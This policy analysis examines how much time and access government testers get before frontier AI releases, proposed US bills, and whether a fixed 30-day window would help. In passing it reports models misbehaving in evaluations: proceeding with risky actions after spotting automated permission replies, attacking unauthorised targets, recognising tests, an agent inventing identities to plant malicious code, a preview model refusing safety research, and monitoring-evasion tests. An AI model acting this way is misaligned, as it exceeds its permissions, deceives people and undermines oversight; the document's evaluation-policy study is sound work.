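OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

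The US institute carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited the clause in the executive order that rules out mandatory licensing and described the tests as voluntary. On that account, the government did not need a legal basis for its request.

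The official was right about the order but left out why OpenAI had good reason to agree. A week earlier, Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5. In June another official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and OpenAI's own results showed Sol matching an earlier Mythos model on one hacking test. OpenAI had also just seen a rival lose its newest product overnight.

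The request gave the institute up to 13 days between the limited release to partners and the general release. The access window in the executive order would already have closed when this period began. Testing this late can still help if the main danger is misuse by strangers, because few people have the model yet. It helps less if the model might cause damage on its own, because 20 organisations could already have connected it to their systems.

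### Contracts and blacklists

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". In March, the Pentagon's supply chain designation also barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work.

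Neither measure concerned testing, and neither kept Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 to the public three months later. Blacklisting a developer also deprives the government of that developer's products.

A contract with a developer is more promising. An agency could agree to buy a company's models on condition that the US institute receives each new one at least 30 days before release. If the company gave only five days, the agency could end the contract or seek damages. This is probably the simplest way for the government to get an enforceable minimum testing period without a new law, but developers might demand a higher price or refuse the deal.

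### The Defense Production Act and Executive Order 14110

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first and to supply information needed for national defence. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023.

Under that order, companies had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including their training plans, who held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Officials would have received a company's account of its tests but had no right to use the model themselves. The order didn't set a testing period or require the company to delay a launch while officials read the results.

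Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made these reports quarterly. The department hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A president could also try to use the act to require testing. It allows officials to inspect a company's "premises or property" to gather information, and a government lawyer could argue that testing a model is a kind of inspection. The company could reply that inspecting its records and buildings is very different from running weeks of experiments on an unreleased product. The maximum penalty for wilfully refusing information is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, though its executives would take a prison sentence more seriously.

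Officials could also treat early access as a service and place a priority order for it. A developer could object that it doesn't sell early access to anyone, so it has no such service to prioritize.

### Bills that would make testing mandatory

Both companies that the government restricted in June have asked for binding rules. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. That demand is consistent with its complaint about the Sol release, since a company can dislike case-by-case requests and still accept a rule that also applies to its rivals.

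The proposals in Congress differ in who would examine a model and what could stop its release.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or developer | What could stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Failure to take part or to supply material | No reported action since its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
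| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA) | An unfinished review, or failure to follow the NSA's recommendations | Before two House committees |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Lack of the regulator's approval | Newly announced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | A decision to block a dangerous model | Discussion draft in the House |
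| FRONTIER Act | Commerce regulator; private verifiers in the July text | A decision to block a dangerous model, in the revised version | Revised version before the House |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | An order from a federal judge | Private draft |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the earliest of these bills on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations to join a testing programme at the Energy Department. On request, the developer would have to supply materials that could include its code, training data and weights, which is the deepest access possible. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release the model outside the company and would face a fine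 of at least $1 million a day.

The bill is much weaker on time because it doesn't set a testing period. A developer could supply the weights the department asks for, release the model the next day, and claim to have complied. The department would have to argue that taking part in the programme includes waiting for the tests to finish. The developer also wouldn't have to pass the tests, since the ban on release depends only on participation and disclosure.

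LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, in a copy from June 2026, still gave the committee referral as the bill's latest action.

The American AI Security Act is clearer about how long testing can take. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to share information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks.

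If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, the NSA could keep working until 31 March, or until 30 April with the extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The 30 days in this bill, like the "up to 30 days" in the executive order, would limit how long the government can take, but under the bill a developer couldn't cut the review to five days by launching early. This would be closer to a guaranteed window than anything now in force in the United States. Gottheimer thinks the government has to do this work because outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

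According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three other bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before each release of an advanced model. The article describes this as formalising what the Trump administration already does, though the White House would presumably reject that description.

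The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies as H.R. 9925, leaves more to private assessors. Its July text would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire an auditor every year to check that they followed them. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the largest developers' frameworks, monitoring and safeguards. These organisations could test a model, but they would mainly review how the company manages risk.

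The bill would also narrow the gap that the state laws leave for developers with large investments but little revenue. It would cover a developer that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

Anthropic's draft bill would restrict the government's power most. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

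Under those rules, Commerce probably could not have taken Fable 5 offline just by sending a letter. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But an evaluator who had seen worrying signs and needed two more weeks to confirm them would struggle to meet the standard, because they would not yet have the evidence.

The proposals also differ on whether to override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

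Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Some Republicans who are sceptical of the industry may help them, but Trump has resisted anything that could hold it back (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

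Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

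## How much time and access have government testers had?

Government testers have had deep access to some models before release, but developers and institutes rarely publish how long that access lasted. Only one of the seven cases in the table below has an exact figure, which is zero days for the UK institute's access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could read its raw reasoning text, but it reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

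### The joint tests of 2024

The AI Security Institute announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. Two months later, Politico reported that three of four major developers had yet to give it the access they had agreed to. Both can be true if the institute started with one developer. The institute says it had carried out "several" such tests by October.

Some of this early access may have been shallow. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about Anthropic's model of that name, infers that the UK institute could do little more than send the model prompts. The post argues that Anthropic would have mentioned any deeper access, and notes that Anthropic described its techniques for getting around refusals as internal. This is weak evidence because it relies on what Anthropic left out. The post contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn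 its safety filters down or off.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "a limited period of pre-deployment access" but gives no dates. The institutes ran separate tests on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. For hacking, the US institute used 40 public challenges, and the UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately.

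The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the launch, so the company could still have acted on them. But they called the findings preliminary and said that more time and resources could have widened the scope of their work and conclusions. They also reported that they could get past "the version of the safeguards" they had tested, which leaves open whether Anthropic changed the safeguards before launch. A report on the tests came out on 19 November, four weeks after the release. A report on a similar joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December.

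### Seven cases

For later models, the evidence comes from developers, the institutes and the press. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at launch, includes sections on tests by outsiders. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) covers the American government's review of the same model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, covers Mythos 5.1, which the UK institute did not test before release.

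In the table, "not stated" means the source in the last column doesn't give the detail. A fuller technical report may give it in some cases.

| Model and release date | Government tester | Days of access before release | Version tested | Safeguards and other depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | US and UK institutes | Not stated ("a limited period") | Not stated | Safeguards on for the jailbreak tests | US AISI |
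| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | Not stated | A pre-release snapshot | Not stated | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | US officials and the UK institute | Not stated (some weeks) | Not stated | Testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | UK institute | Not stated ("limited") | Not stated | Raw reasoning text; cyber classifiers off | OpenAI; The Next Web |
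| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | US government | Not stated (the framework allows up to 30) | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, early September 2026 | UK institute | 0 | None | None | Ticong |
| Gemini 4 Argon, announced September 2026 | UK institute | Not stated (testing was under way by 12 October) | Not stated | Not stated | Narayan |

Fourteen of the 21 table cells on length, version and depth read "Not stated", including six of the seven on length. Without knowing the first day of access, nobody can calculate how long testers had access or compare it with the 30 days in the executive order or the 20 business days in the EU Code.

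For Fable 5, Anthropic reported only that testers spent thousands of hours in total. That doesn't show how long the testing lasted, since fifty people working 40 hours a week would reach 2,000 hours in one week, while ten people would need five. The total also combines government and private testers' hours, so the UK institute's share is unknown.

### GPT-6 Astra: deep access and little time

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of hacking ability, so outside tests mattered more than usual. Before release, the UK institute tested whether the model would misbehave in simulated work, such as by attacking systems it had no permission to access, and how easily people could monitor it by reading its reasoning.

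For the second, the institute ran four tests in which the model answers questions or solves problems without using tools. It couldn't complete the agentic tests, in which a model carries out a longer task with software tools, so it knew less about how well Astra could escape monitoring in practice. OpenAI reports this limitation alongside the institute's comment about limited testing time. The institute didn't directly blame the lack of time for the unfinished tests, but that seems the most likely cause.

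The interface also left out up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning on long simulated hacking tasks. The institute plans to use such summaries to monitor models during its own hacking tests, so missing summaries could make later tests less safe and less informative.

The institute had the raw reasoning text for at least some of its work, which let it learn things it could not have learned from the model's actions alone. For example, Astra sometimes asked for permission to do something risky, received only automated replies, and went ahead anyway. In some of these cases, the raw text showed that Astra had recognised the replies as automated. Without that text, an evaluator would have had to guess whether the model had misunderstood them.

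The number of runs was also substantial. The institute ran one version of its simulated hacking test 500 times and another 499 times.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, the AI Security Institute published a report on these simulations. The Next Web reported that the institute had run them with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters for dangerous hacking requests, switched off. The institute describes itself as a "trusted testing partner" that can disable developers' classifiers to measure what a model can do. But the model can still refuse requests because of its training, so this gives testers less access than a helpful-only version would.

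Private evaluators had comparable access to Astra, and in one respect perhaps better:

- Apollo Research had a near-final version for three days, with fast access to visible reasoning text for two of them.
- SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had a helpful-only checkpoint, another pre-release checkpoint and two versions with safeguards.
- Four private companies that attacked the safeguards received feedback on which stage had blocked each attempt.

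OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version in its sections on the UK institute's tests. The institute may have had one, but government testers can't assume they get the deepest access available.

Apollo had only three days to test the model, which often recognised that it was being tested. For both reasons, Apollo thought the low rates of bad behaviour weren't substantial evidence either way. If OpenAI counted Apollo's work towards its duties under the EU Code, it would need a good reason for allowing three days instead of the Code's usual 20.

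When OpenAI released the model, the UK institute was still running experiments to find out whether Astra attacked forbidden targets only when it knew they were fake. If so, the results would be much less worrying. Astra often suspected, sometimes correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. A longer testing period might have settled the question before the launch, although finding out what a model believes could also take months.

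Much less is public about the American review. Sam Altman called it a "productive process", according to Axios, which doesn't say how long it took. A full 30-day review before the release on 3 September would have started on 4 August, the day the White House explained its newly finished framework to companies. A shorter review seems more likely, unless officials started under an earlier arrangement. OpenAI describes outside tests on monitoring, biology and hacking, but none by the US government.

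### Anthropic: from early versions to no access

Anthropic has described giving government testers unusually deep access. In September 2025, according to Ticong, the company said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information. They also had early safeguards and classifier data while they looked for ways around these protections. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

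Access at several stages is particularly useful for testing safeguards. If testers find a way past a filter in the first version, they can check whether the fix works in the next. With access to only one version, they would have to rely on the developer's claim that it does.

Early versions can differ from the released model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, labelled "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview". They found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot often refused to help with safety-related research. If Anthropic reduced such refusals in the last days of training, the finding wouldn't apply to the model that customers received. Readers can tell from the "Preview" label that the results are for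 an early version, which they couldn't tell from a developer's safety report that gave only the model's name.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also been allowed enough usage to run very long tests. It reports running Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 an average of ten times each on one simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Ten full runs would use a billion tokens, which would take 100 days under a limit of 10 million tokens a day. Some of the runs may have happened after release, but the developers clearly weren't holding the institute to a tight limit.

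In the summer of 2026, the institute tested Mythos 5 with Anthropic's cyber safeguards off and with access to the open internet. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected American organisations, so the British testers had access that almost no one else outside the United States had. However, the institute discovered problems with these tests on 28 July, seven weeks after the partner release. The tests are therefore better evidence of how deeply the institute could test the model than of its access before release.

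Across 122 runs, the institute found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests.

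Developers have a reasonable argument for attaching conditions to deep access, because a tester that switches off a model's safeguards and connects it to the internet can cause the kind of damage it is trying to prevent. But those conditions could require containment without shortening the test.

A few weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This caused unease in the British government, according to the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. The White House's request to keep new models from the institute explains the decision better than the pause in hacking tests does. The pause might have been one reason, but it doesn't explain why the institute had no access at all.

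### Testing between two releases

Government testers can also gain time if a developer delays a model's general release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which partners received 13 days before the general public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have "tested and approved" the model first. The source said this was because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

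No published agreement or order sets a gap of 13 days. The length seems to have depended on how long officials needed and how long OpenAI was willing to wait, so the next developer can learn little from it about what to expect.

The institutes can sometimes test a model without the developer's help. The US and UK institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability around the fourth week of July 2026, apparently after Moonshot opened the model to users but before it published the weights, a step that can't be reversed. The institutes probably used the hosted service like any other customer, which is shallow access and would have given them about a week to reach a first result.

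### The 2025 report on shortened testing

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people and said the cuts affected both the company's staff and other groups that assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the report's main comparison, that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless".

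The Financial Times reported that tests often used earlier versions of a model instead of the final one, according to *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a post on a personal website. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, citing its automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict the report, because a company can test a near-final model with good automated tools and still allow only five days for it. Automation reduces the time needed to run a familiar test, but it helps less with designing a new one or working out why a model failed. "Near final" also means that some tests used a version that OpenAI later changed. Whether that matters depends on the changes, which outsiders can't see.

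The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the cut in testing time. Six months is about how long OpenAI used GPT-4 internally before release, and an individual tester might have had it for only part of that time, whereas the "days" seem to refer to how long individual testers had. The accounts also don't single out government testers, so they aren't evidence of how long the US or UK institute had.

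Disclosures since then have been mixed. According to dates that miclchen compiled, METR received a GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before the model's release in August 2025. Apollo first received Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release in February 2026, and later that year it had Astra for only three days. METR and Apollo are private evaluators, and the nearest equivalent from a government is the UK institute's complaint about Astra.

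Testing windows could still be as short as a few days 17 months after the Financial Times report, even for a model with critical hacking abilities. But these cases don't establish a trend. OpenAI gave METR four weeks and Apollo three days, but they were testing different models for different things. A fair comparison would need the same evaluator's testing dates for successive OpenAI models.

### What these cases can prove about the agreements

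The published cases show that voluntary arrangements can lead to real testing before release, sometimes early enough for the developer to act on the results, though we can't tell from them whether an agreement required it. If a developer gave the institute 15 days to test a model, the institute's report would look the same whether the agreement promised ten days or none.

The refusal over Mythos 5.1 is better evidence of what the UK arrangement requires. The institute had no access before release, and no one is known to have accused Anthropic of breaking an agreement, as one would expect if the company had never promised access to every model. British officials might instead have kept quiet to protect the relationship, but the published memorandum with Anthropic doesn't mention access.

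Selective disclosure can make government testers' access look better than it is. Suppose a developer releases ten models and gives a government tester 21 days with four of them, two days with three and no access to the other three. The average is nine days, but if the public learns only about the first four, it appears to be 21. This can happen without anyone lying, because a test that didn't take place usually produces no report. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a letter to a parliamentary committee and from unnamed officials.

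Governments also withhold information. The UK institute didn't publish its biology findings on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the biology results in the joint report come only from American tests. The US institute has since stopped publishing its assessments.

A tester's complaint about time is stronger evidence than a lack of complaints. OpenAI published the UK institute's remark about limited testing time even though it reflected poorly on the company, so there's little reason to doubt it. If another safety report contains no such remark, the testers may have had plenty of time, or they may have kept quiet because they wanted access to the next model.

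Developers could clear up much of the uncertainty about testers' time and access by publishing the first and last day of each test and the version used. OpenAI came close to this for Apollo's test, giving the number of days and describing the version as near-final. It could have done the same for the UK institute's test.

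## Would a fixed minimum window improve testing?

A fixed minimum window would probably improve tests of the most capable models, because testers could plan around a period that the developer can't cut short. It would help much less if the developer delivered the final version late or limited how much testers could use it. On reasonable assumptions, 30 days is just enough for one demanding hacking test and a retest on the final version.

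### The case for a minimum

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A serious test takes a known minimum of work.
2. Developers gain by releasing early.
3. Testers whom a developer can refuse can't insist on more time.
4. A government should therefore fix a period in advance that developers may not shorten.

A fixed testing period suits existing tests better than searches for unknown problems, because testers know roughly how much work a familiar test takes, while an open-ended investigation is much harder to plan. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators with one to three weeks can use public benchmarks and basic prompts, but usually lack the time to design new tests, build software around the model or repeat tests that failed. In the summer of 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, expected to spend two days at OpenAI studying how its agents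 had broken into Hugging Face, but spent six, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

Developers gain by releasing early because customers and investors reward the company with the best model. Rushing can also hurt developers, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had "temporarily slowed model development". But a developer bears all the losses from a delay and only part of the harm if its model helps someone attack a hospital, so even a careful company will tend to choose a shorter test than the public would want.

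The premise about refusal is the best supported. The UK institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release and reported limited testing time with Astra.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if time is what testers lack. A tester with 30 days and a strict rate limit may learn less than one with 10 days and no rate limit. The conclusion also assumes that one minimum length can suit very different tests.

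### Three successes or six

The UK's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models can hack on their own. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, tested before deployment, was the first to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

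The AI Security Institute later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the older one had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

If 30% and 60% are the true success rates, an attacker with three tries would take over the network 66% of the time with the older checkpoint (1 − 0.7³) and 94% of the time with the newer one (1 − 0.4³). An official who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the model, even though both checkpoints had the same name. (Neither figure is a forecast for a well-protected company, because the simulation has no active defenders.)

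However, ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack. If the two versions were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.37 (two-sided Fisher's exact test), and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With 3 successes in 10 for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 to meet that threshold. Each result is also imprecise, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer checkpoint probably was better, though, because the Cooling Tower result also favors it.

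To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 42 runs of each version. The usual approximation is:

n ≈ [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 42

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.45 is the average of the two rates. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 49 runs of each. With ten runs of each, it would detect the difference about 12% of the time.

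Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. The same formula gives about 356 runs of each version to distinguish 30% from 40%. Testers can learn more from each run by comparing how many steps the model completed, since an attempt that fails at step 30 shows more ability than one that fails at step 5.

### Fitting the test into 30 days

Ignoring public holidays, 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, depending on the start day. The table shows how a team might use them for this one test. All the durations are assumptions, not the institute's figures.

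| Step | Assumed weekdays | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 3 | Connects the model to the simulated network and fixes bugs |
| Elicitation | 5 | Tries different prompts and tools to get the model's best performance |
| Runs | 4 | Makes 42 attempts |
| Expert review | 4 | Checks how the model succeeded and why it failed |
| Retest on the final checkpoint | 4 | Makes another 42 attempts and reviews them more briefly |
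| Total | 20 | |

This plan fills the shortest 30-day window completely and leaves two spare days in the longest. If the connection failed for three days, the team would have to cut something in either case. With a two-week window, it would have to stop halfway through the first set of runs. A one-week window would end while the team was still working out how to get the best performance from the model.

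The final checkpoint has to arrive at least four weekdays before release to leave time for the retest. A rule that set only the total length of the window would let the developer deliver that checkpoint on the last afternoon. Setting two periods would be better, such as 30 days in total and at least a week with the version the developer intends to release.

The team also needs a generous usage limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per run. If every run used that many, 42 runs in four days would use about a billion tokens a day. If each run takes ten hours (another assumption), 42 runs in a row would take more than 17 days, so the team has to do several at once. Ten at a time would take about two days.

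Expert review is harder to speed up. Nobody can read 42 transcripts of that length in four days, so reviewers need help from AI. METR and Redwood had to hand much of their analysis at OpenAI to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A person would still have to check the most important cases, for example to see whether the model had exploited a flaw in the simulation that wouldn't exist in a real network.

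The plan covers only hacking and uses only an existing test. Other teams could test biological risks at the same time, but a team that needed a completely new test would have to design it before the window opened or lose much of the month.

### Proposals for minimum time and graded depth

Two proposals from January 2026 set out levels of testing that differ in length and depth. Charnock and colleagues classify the access evaluators receive, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies audits by how confident readers can be in the conclusions.

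| Proposal and level | Time | Access | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues, level 1 | At least 20 business days | Prompts and answers, reasoning text, versions with reduced safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Charnock and colleagues, level 2 | At least 20 business days | Also fine-tuning and word probabilities | Significant jumps in capability |
| Charnock and colleagues, level 3 | More than 20 business days | Also activations, gradients and full access to safety filters | The largest jumps, or launches that depend on the results |
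| *Frontier AI Auditing*, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions, through an interface | All frontier AI, as a starting point |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, moderate assurance | Months at least | Also some model internals, internal documents and staff interviews | The most advanced developers, as a near-term goal |
| *Frontier AI Auditing*, high assurance | Several years | All models and all relevant company activities | Not yet feasible |
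| *Frontier AI Auditing*, very high assurance | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Not yet feasible |

Charnock and colleagues take their 20 days from the EU Code rather than from the work a test involves. They read the figure as a requirement, but the Code gives it as an example. Their levels also differ much more in depth of access than in time, so a minor update gets the same 20 days as a model with a significant jump in capability.

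*Frontier AI Auditing* bases the length of an evaluation on the conclusion the auditor wants to support, which is a better way to choose it. In its example of limited assurance, a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but such an evaluation can miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and it relies heavily on the company's own statements. Auditors need months to reach moderate assurance. A 30-day minimum before each launch could therefore support only the lowest of the four assurance levels, unless the testers had already been working with the company for some time.

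The proposal also gives rough cost estimates, which it describes as very uncertain. An audit with limited assurance might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one with moderate assurance $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The debate about depth is older. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send prompts and read the answers. Charnock and colleagues draw on that paper to warn that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could send prompts for a year without finding it, so a longer window is a poor substitute for deeper access.

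*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access because it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on models of any design, and reveals how the system actually behaves. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so its position is compatible with requiring deeper access for some tests. The Last Ones requires a model with tools and plenty of tokens but no access to its internals, while such access helps in a search for backdoors. A rule could guarantee black-box access to everyone and require deeper access for tests that depend on it.

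### Objections to a fixed minimum

The most obvious drawback of a fixed minimum window is delay, which was David Sacks's reason for preferring 30 days to 90. A developer could avoid much of the delay by handing over an earlier checkpoint while its staff finish the model, as it could under the executive order's window. For instance, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, which was long enough for a 30-day window with the last week kept for a retest.

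A delay hurts a developer more if its rivals don't face it. A rule for everyone who sells in a country would stop any of them from gaining an advantage there by testing less. It would do little to delay a foreign company that publishes its weights online, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Such a company could gain up to a month on competitors that had to wait. This is a good reason to reserve the longest windows for models that can do much more harm than anything already available to download.

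Longer access also raises a security concern because it gives attackers more time to steal a tester's login. Charnock and colleagues noted in September that attackers often get into organisations with stolen credentials, and that leaked keys can keep working for months. With deep enough access, an attacker might be able to copy the weights or remove safety controls.

But the risk of the weights leaking depends more on the kind of access than on the number of days. Someone with a copy of the weights could lose it on the first day, while a tester who only sends prompts never holds them, even over 30 days. For deeper tests, evaluators can work on the developer's premises. In its summary of Casper and colleagues' paper, Apollo Research mentions secure rooms as a protection against theft. A government could therefore require a minimum period and let the developer choose a secure place for the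 tests.

A guaranteed month does little good if officials have nobody free to do the testing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the UK and US institutes among the evaluators that lack the resources to keep up with developers. The US institute's $10 million a year would pay for 17 to 33 limited-assurance audits at the costs estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*, if the institute spent the money on nothing else. The comparison is rough because the estimates are for private auditors, but the institute probably couldn't spend a full month on every model.

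A minimum could allow for this by binding only the developer. Officials could waive the rest of the period if they finished in 12 days or had nobody available. A guaranteed period might even help a small team more than a large one, because the small team could finish testing one model before starting the next without worrying that the second would already be released.

Some developers might also give testers only the minimum. Suppose three companies now give testers 3, 10 and 35 days, an average of 16. If a law set a minimum of 20 days and all three gave exactly 20, the average would rise, but testers would lose 15 days with the third company's model. If that model were the most dangerous of the three, testing might get worse overall. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring "adequate" time as well as a minimum, so that a developer with an unusually dangerous model couldn't assume 20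 days was enough.

Frequent updates are a harder problem. If five developers each release four major models a year and each model gets a 30-day window, an average of one to two windows will be open at a time. If every monthly update needs a window, about five will be open at once, and each company will start a new one almost as soon as the last one ends. An institute would struggle to keep up with that, and developers would have a reason to hold safety fixes for the next major release.

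Leaving out small updates would solve the workload problem but could miss real changes. The AI Security Institute concluded from the results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview that later versions of a model can change the institute's estimates even without a new model release. A rule based on version numbers would also let the developer decide which updates count as small.

### Alternatives to a fixed period

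A capability trigger handles updates better than version numbers do. Testers run a quick check on every update and order the full test only if the result is worrying. The check can be much smaller than 42 runs because it only has to show that a full test may be needed. Suppose the current version is known to finish The Last Ones 30% of the time, and testers order a full test whenever an update finishes at least 5 of 10 attempts. If the update's true rate is 60%, they will order the test 83% of the time. If the update is no better than the old version, they will still order it 15% of the time.

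Those are reasonable odds for a check that takes little effort, but someone has to run it. Charnock and colleagues point out in their September paper that many possible triggers, such as giving a model more tools or changing how the company monitors it, are visible only inside the company, so testers would depend on the developer to tell them. The two sides might also disagree about whether a change was large enough, an argument that a fixed period avoids.

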